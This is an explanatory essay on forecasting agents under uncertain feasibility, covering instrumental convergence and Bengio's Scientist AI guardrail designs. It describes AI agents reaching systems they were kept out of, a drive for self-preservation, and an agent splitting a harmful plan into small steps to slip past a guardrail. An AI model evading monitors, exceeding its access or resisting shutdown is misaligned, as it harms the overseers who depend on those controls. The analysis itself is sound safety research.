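Learning can take a long time even for a very clever agent. To measure a probability of about 50% with a typical error of one percentage point, an agent needs around 2,500 trials. If each trial takes a day and the agent can run only one at a time, that is almost seven years. The agent might finish sooner by running trials in parallel or by using what it already knows. A superb chemist in a new laboratory doesn't have to rediscover chemistry, but she may still have to wait for the results of an experiment.

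The theorem also allows an agent's model to miss rare obstacles. With δ = 0.1 and goals of 51 stages, the error bound for the probability of a result that happens once in 1,000 attempts is about 0.007, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard with a model in which that result never happens. Similarly, a driver may know a city well enough to reach almost any address without knowing which road floods once every few years.

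An agent can also succeed at a single goal without a good model of its environment. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any information about why the room gets cold. The theorem is about agents that are good at many different goals, so the predictor can't use it to conclude that an agent without a good model will fail at a particular goal.

### Plans the predictor wouldn't recognise

A predictor can also be wrong because the agent knows more about the environment. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents as cognitively uncontainable when they may use options we wouldn't think of. This is most likely in rich domains, which have more strategies than the predictor can consider.

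An agent can find options the predictor missed without being more intelligent overall. A program that is worse than a person at most things may search a different set of strategies and find one that surprises everybody. Such a surprise shows that the predictor's list of plans was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the program will succeed at whatever it tries.

Sometimes the predictor would recognise a good plan once it saw it. Arbital reserves the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for agents that know facts we don't and can use them to make plans we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because to understand it they would have had to know, among other things, that a liquid absorbs heat when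 it evaporates.

Showing the predictor the plan would therefore not always correct its estimate of f. An 11th-century builder who inspected the drawing and saw no reason it should work might become more confident that the house would stay hot. He would have to see the machine running or learn the physics to correct his estimate.

A pinball player, like a chess player, can cheat. The reader who discussed tokamaks listed nine ways to get a high score without playing well, such as using a magnet to move the ball, and chaos theory doesn't rule out any of them. Test designers can also misjudge what options an agent has. OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing in July 2026 had reached computer systems that the company meant to keep them out of.

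Weather experts were once too confident that no one could forecast well just by learning from past weather. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made the "butterfly effect" famous, was among the doubters. One estimate was that it would take about 10^30 years of data. AI models now do it with about forty years of data, and on many common measures they beat the best physics-based forecasts.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this happens because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. They think the models therefore learn how those movements usually affect the larger pattern, without tracking errors in the movements themselves. They tested this with Pangu-Weather, an AI forecasting system whose versions move forward by different lengths of time. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour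 at a time, and so has to handle faster changes, did so for only 2.0 days.

The doubters were wrong about the method, but chaos still limits how far ahead such models can forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* also disputes the two-week limit, reporting that some starting conditions lead to accurate forecasts well beyond it. However, the researchers found those conditions by adjusting them to reduce the forecast's error, which a forecaster can't do in advance because measuring the error requires knowing how the weather turned out.

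People who disagree about superintelligence make both kinds of mistake. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if planning were impossible wherever chaos is common, people couldn't plan either. That is a good reply to a sceptic who thinks chaos alone would stop an AI from taking over the world. But the essay also claims that chaos wouldn't prevent a takeover, and this needs as much support as the opposite claim that conquering the world is a no-win game.

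## What can be predicted while feasibility is uncertain

A predictor who can't settle whether a goal is feasible can still make useful forecasts, as long as they don't depend on the answer.

### Forecasts with a condition

The simplest prediction is a conditional forecast that the agent will achieve the goal if it is feasible. The probability of success given feasibility is the agent's skill, s, so a predictor who knows only that the agent is very strong can still be confident in this forecast. An investor with the best team of geologists can say, "If there is oil under this land, they will find it," without having a view on whether there is any.

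Such a forecast can guide a decision. Suppose a bank believes that a gang of robbers is clever enough to find any weakness in its security, but doesn't know whether there is one. The bank should spend its money on finding and removing weaknesses, which lowers f, rather than on hiding them, which would lower s only for a less capable gang.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check. People who bet on one normally call off the bet if the condition turns out to be false. If the geologists find nothing, the investor can say there was no oil, and someone would have to find oil there to prove him wrong. If neither the chemist nor anyone else ever finds a drug that stops ageing, we may never learn whether the drug was impossible or everyone missed it.

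The predictor can avoid this by choosing a condition that someone can check without waiting for the agent's result. "If the coast road is open at five, we will catch the six o'clock flight" could turn out to be plainly wrong. But it covers fewer cases, because the friend might get there by the farmer's private track even if the coast road is closed. A condition that is easy to check usually describes only one of the ways the goal could be feasible.

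### The cost of always sounding certain

People often need an unconditional forecast. A hedged forecast divides the probability among success and the likely kinds of failure, as the passenger did when he split it between two flights and going home.

We can measure what a predictor loses by not hedging. A common way to score a forecast is the log loss,

loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened),

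where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. Lower is better, and a forecaster who gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0. Saying 50% costs 0.69 nats whatever happens. Saying 99% costs only 0.01 if the agent succeeds but 4.61 if it fails.

Suppose half of the goals that strong agents pursue are feasible, and the agents achieve every feasible one. A predictor who believes that strong agents get what they want, and so always says 99%, has an average loss of

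½ × 0.01 + ½ × 4.61 = 2.31 nats.

A predictor who always says 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If the agents achieve 50 of 100 goals, the first predictor will have given the exact sequence of results a probability of about 6 × 10^−101, and the second about 8 × 10^−31.

Hedging also does better under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, by 0.25 to 0.49. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the log loss's severe penalty for confident mistakes. Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability.

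Always predicting a 99% chance that an agent will achieve its goal scores better than always predicting 50% if agents achieve more than about 85% of their goals. The 99% prediction therefore works well for whether a driver will reach the airport or Stockfish will beat an amateur. It is a mistake to use it for goals whose success rate nobody knows.

Hedging keeps a predictor from being overconfident, but it doesn't help it tell which goals are feasible. Some ability to judge feasibility is useful even when it falls far short of proof. Suppose a third predictor can tell feasible goals from infeasible ones 90% of the time, and assigns 90% to goals it judges feasible and 10% to the others. Its average loss is 0.33 nats, less than half the loss from always assigning 50%.

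A predictor should not default to 50% for every goal it is uncertain about. If three companies bid for one mining licence and the predictor gives each a 50% chance, the chances add up to 150%. If it knows nothing that separates them, it should give each a third. A floor or ceiling on the probability also changes the answer. If the ceiling is 10%, the predictor should never say 50%, however little else it knows.

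A good hedge also covers what the agent might do if it can't achieve its goal. Robbers who can't open a safe might leave quietly, take a hostage or set fire to the building. If a forecast gives them a 50% chance of opening the safe and groups every other outcome as failure, the bank can't use it to decide which of these to prepare for.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

A predictor can also forecast what an agent will seek on the way to its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and discusses five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. For example, an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a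 reason to gain resources, because it could use them to build more computers.

This kind of prediction requires little knowledge of the agent's final goals. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He accepts that the agent's specific actions would remain unpredictable.

The thesis is about what agents will pursue. Predicting that an agent will gain resources is a stronger claim than predicting that it will seek them, because it also requires the resources to be attainable. The stronger prediction is often safe even when we don't know whether the final goal is feasible. Nobody knows whether any drug could stop human ageing, but the chemist will need staff and equipment to find out. We can expect her to look for money and to get some, because we can think of several ways to raise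 it ourselves, and she should do at least as well. For "raise some money", f is close to 1, whatever its value for the drug.

That confidence disappears when the intermediate aim is specific or contested. If fifty laboratories apply for one large grant, the chemist's chance of winning it depends on the other forty-nine. Focusing on intermediate aims therefore avoids the problem of feasibility only when the aim is broad and can be reached in many ways. Otherwise, we still need to know whether the intermediate aim is feasible.

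How hard the agent tries also depends on how feasible it thinks the goal is. Suppose new equipment would raise the chemist's chance of finding the drug from 50% to 80% if such a drug is possible. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is possible, the equipment raises her overall chance by 9 percentage points. If she thinks there is a 1% chance, it adds only 0.3 points, which she may not think is worth years of fundraising. To predict what she will do, we need to know what she believes about f, even if she is wrong.

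Bostrom attaches similar conditions to his most dramatic forecast. He argues that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would send out self-copying spacecraft and gather resources in every direction until the expansion of the universe put the rest beyond reach. The forecast assumes an agent that faces no serious opposition and has the technology to expand with little effort. Agents that lack that technology or compete with others of similar power may find that more resources aren't worth the effort. An agent that starts late may find that its rivals have taken everything. If an agent suspects that other superintelligences exist, Bostrom writes, its reasons become complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

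A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources an agent will use. Bostrom points out that an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would stop only if further counting meant giving up something else it cared about.

The other four aims have exceptions too. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Bostrom also describes agents with a reason to change their own goals. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises, because they will then trust it. Two states that could do this could make the land deal that they couldn't otherwise rely on each other to keep. Anyone who expected each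 state always to protect its original goals would be wrong.

### What a failure reveals about a goal

Predictors also infer goals from results. If a strong agent usually gets what it wants, and something hasn't happened, they may conclude that the agent didn't want it. The reliability of this inference depends on f.

Let w be the predictor's initial probability that the agent wants G, and assume that G never comes about unless the agent wants it. If G then fails to happen, Bayes' theorem gives

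P(wants G | no G) = w(1 − fs) / [w(1 − fs) + (1 − w)].

Suppose w = 0.9 and s = 0.95, and the agent does not achieve G. A predictor that puts f at 0.95 should lower its belief that the agent wants G from 0.9 to 0.47, while one that puts f at 0.3 should lower it only to 0.87. The table shows how each predictor would explain the failure.

| Explanation | Probability if f = 0.95 | Probability if f = 0.3 |
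|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't want G | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| It wanted G, but G wasn't feasible | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| It wanted G but missed a plan that would have worked | 0.23 | 0.02 |

If the true f is 0.3, the first predictor's mistake could be dangerous. Similarly, a shopkeeper who thinks his locks are useless might conclude after a year without a burglary that nobody wants to rob him, and stop locking the door. If the locks were keeping burglars out, he has misread the evidence and removed his only protection.

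Repeated failures can make the error worse. Suppose the agent has two opportunities to achieve G, with everything else unchanged, and fails both times. If the first predictor treats the failures as independent, its belief that the agent wants G falls to 0.08. But if G wasn't feasible the first time, it wasn't feasible the second time either, so the second failure adds less evidence than the first. The belief should be 0.32 for a predictor who starts with f = 0.95, and still 0.86 for one who starts with f = 0.3.

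An observer can learn about an agent's goal by watching what it does, without waiting for the result. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) developed a program that infers goals from actions, including actions that end in failure. In one test puzzle, an agent collects keys to open doors and reach a gem. The program assumes that the agent plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. A key wasted on the wrong door can therefore be evidence about which gem the agent wants, even if the agent never reaches it.

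*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary et al., 2021) extended this approach to agents that confuse similar goals or carry out their plans badly. Its model explained people's guesses about an agent's goal better than the alternatives tested. In puzzles like these, though, the observer can see the whole layout and work out whether the gem is within reach. Outside such puzzles, a predictor also has to consider that the agent may have planned well but met an obstacle the predictor can't see.

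### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper suggests using the system as a guardrail for other AIs. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability were too high.

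The guardrail has to predict agents that may be stronger than it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can do this without being an agent itself, much as a criminologist can predict burglaries without committing any. Scientist AI would consider that the truth of a sentence and the writer's intentions could both help explain why someone wrote it.

A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), develops this further by proposing training data that separates what someone claimed from what is true. If an AI agent writes that its software patch is harmless, the data should record only that the agent wrote this. The system should then be able to forecast other agents' plans and deceptions, although it can't observe intentions directly and can only infer their probability. The paper suggests that a recognisable sign of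 intention is that an agent reliably produces an outcome that would almost never happen by chance. This is a good sign for agents that succeed, but an agent whose goal isn't feasible produces no such outcome, so the system would have to infer its intentions from other evidence.

Uncertainty about feasibility enters these estimates through the theories. The system would weigh each theory by how probable it is given the data:

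P(harm | action) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose an AI agent asks to install a program on a company's server. Scientist AI considers three theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The server is isolated | 70% | 0.1% |
| It connects to a few office computers | 25% | 1% |
| It offers a route into the payment system | 5% | 90% |

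The average is 4.8%, nearly all of it from the third theory. This hedged forecast could be a good one. But if the system had never thought of a route into the payment system, its estimate would have been about 0.3%, and more careful averaging wouldn't have helped.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2026 paper. They prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but they measure the danger by an ideal forecast from the available data. They leave open whether those data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They argue that a harmful plan would usually need the guardrail to make many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a mental-health chatbot can cause widespread harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 10,000 of its replies. If 1% of comparable predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent,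 the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The paper doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and mistakes about feasibility often aren't. A predictor that wrongly treats the payment system as unreachable may approve every step of an attack on it because of that one error. If the data support the conclusion that the system is unreachable, the ideal forecast contains the same error.

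A strong agent might also divide a harmful plan into small steps. The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. If the limit is 0.1 and an agent needs 100 answers that each add 0.05, the guardrail would release all of them. The chance of harm would then rise from 0.1% to 13% if the increases add up. Bengio and colleagues note that individually acceptable answers could have a larger effect together, and that whoever deploys the system must check the whole sequence.

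Forecasts can also change what is feasible, because feasibility depends on what other people will do. Suppose investors will fund a mine only if Scientist AI gives it more than a 50% chance of opening. With their money it has an 80% chance, and without it 5%. Forecasts of 80% and 5% would then both be accurate, and whichever one Scientist AI gives determines whether the mine is funded. In other cases no forecast is accurate. Suppose a bank changes the code to its safe whenever it hears that a robbery is likely to succeed. After a high forecast, the robbery will probably fail because the code has changed, and after a low one, it will probably succeed because the code is the same.

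The 2025 paper proposes asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This question has a definite answer, but the answer describes a situation that no longer exists once the forecast is public. In the 2026 version, the software around the predictor chooses between self-consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can inspect. If no forecast is self-consistent, the software can pick the one that comes closest.

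So far, these papers describe a design and the conditions it should meet, not a finished system. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and recommends adding other, partly independent controls. If two controls independently miss 10% of dangerous actions each, together they miss 1%. But if both rely on the same mistaken belief about what is feasible, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

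### When to treat an unknown goal as feasible

In the server example, a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would approve the program, because the average is 4.8%. But if the third theory is true, the real chance is 90%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines a more cautious rule, which judges each action by the most alarming theory that is still plausible. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one member has the right theory but nobody knows which. An action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so.

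The rule ranks theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the server example, the third theory has 5% of the total. If α is 0.04, the theory counts as plausible and the guardrail blocks the program. If α is 0.1, it doesn't count, the highest remaining estimate is 1%, and the guardrail approves the program.

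Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never underestimates the chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, for example, α must be below 0.00005. With α that small, the rule treats a harmful goal as feasible until the evidence has almost ruled it out, so the forecast f × s becomes s.

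They tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The player learned from each reward which arms paid best, but the machine exploded if a single reward was too large, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

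The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when it allowed only very small risks, but not when its limit was looser. Under a 10% limit, a player could take a 10% risk on each of 25 turns, which would give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A lower limit may therefore remove some of the apparent need for alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate, a problem that matters most when the agent is stronger than the predictor.

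Whether the false alarms are justified depends on how bad the harm would be compared with blocking a harmless action. Suppose a predictor can't tell whether harm is feasible for 2,000 of an agent's proposed actions, and ten of them would cause it. Blocking all 2,000 prevents the ten harms but also stops 1,990 harmless actions. This is worthwhile if each harm would be more than 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless action. Losing a hospital's records would probably be that much worse than an hour's delay, but a badly formatted spreadsheet would not.

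More generally, let L be the cost of the harm and c the cost of blocking the action. If harm can happen only when it is feasible, blocking is worthwhile when

f > c / (s × L).

Suppose s is close to 1, a block costs £100, and the harm would cost £10 million. The predictor should then block whenever f is above 0.00001. It doesn't need to know whether f is 0.01 or 0.9, because it should block either way. If the harm would cost only £200, the predictor needs to know whether f is above 0.5, and the cautious rule would often give the wrong answer.

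The calculation assumes that blocking an action is safe, but a guardrail that stopped a medical AI from ordering an urgent drug could kill the patient. The 2026 paper similarly assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and says that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis.

The cautious assumption about feasibility also depends on whether we fear the agent's success or rely on it. The bank should assume that the robbers can open the safe, but a patient awaiting an experimental operation shouldn't assume that it can work, however brilliant the surgeon is, and should put his affairs in order beforehand.

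In either case, the predictor should use the cautious value of f to make decisions, but not to learn about the agent. Suppose a company's staff believe there is a 90% chance that an AI agent wants to reach the payment system. To be safe, they assume that reaching it is certainly feasible, and they put the agent's skill at 0.95. Months pass and the agent doesn't reach the system. If the staff use f = 1 in the earlier formula, their probability that the agent wants to get in falls to 0.31, and they may decide to relax the guardrail. If their best estimate of f was 0.3, the probability should have fallen only to 0.87.
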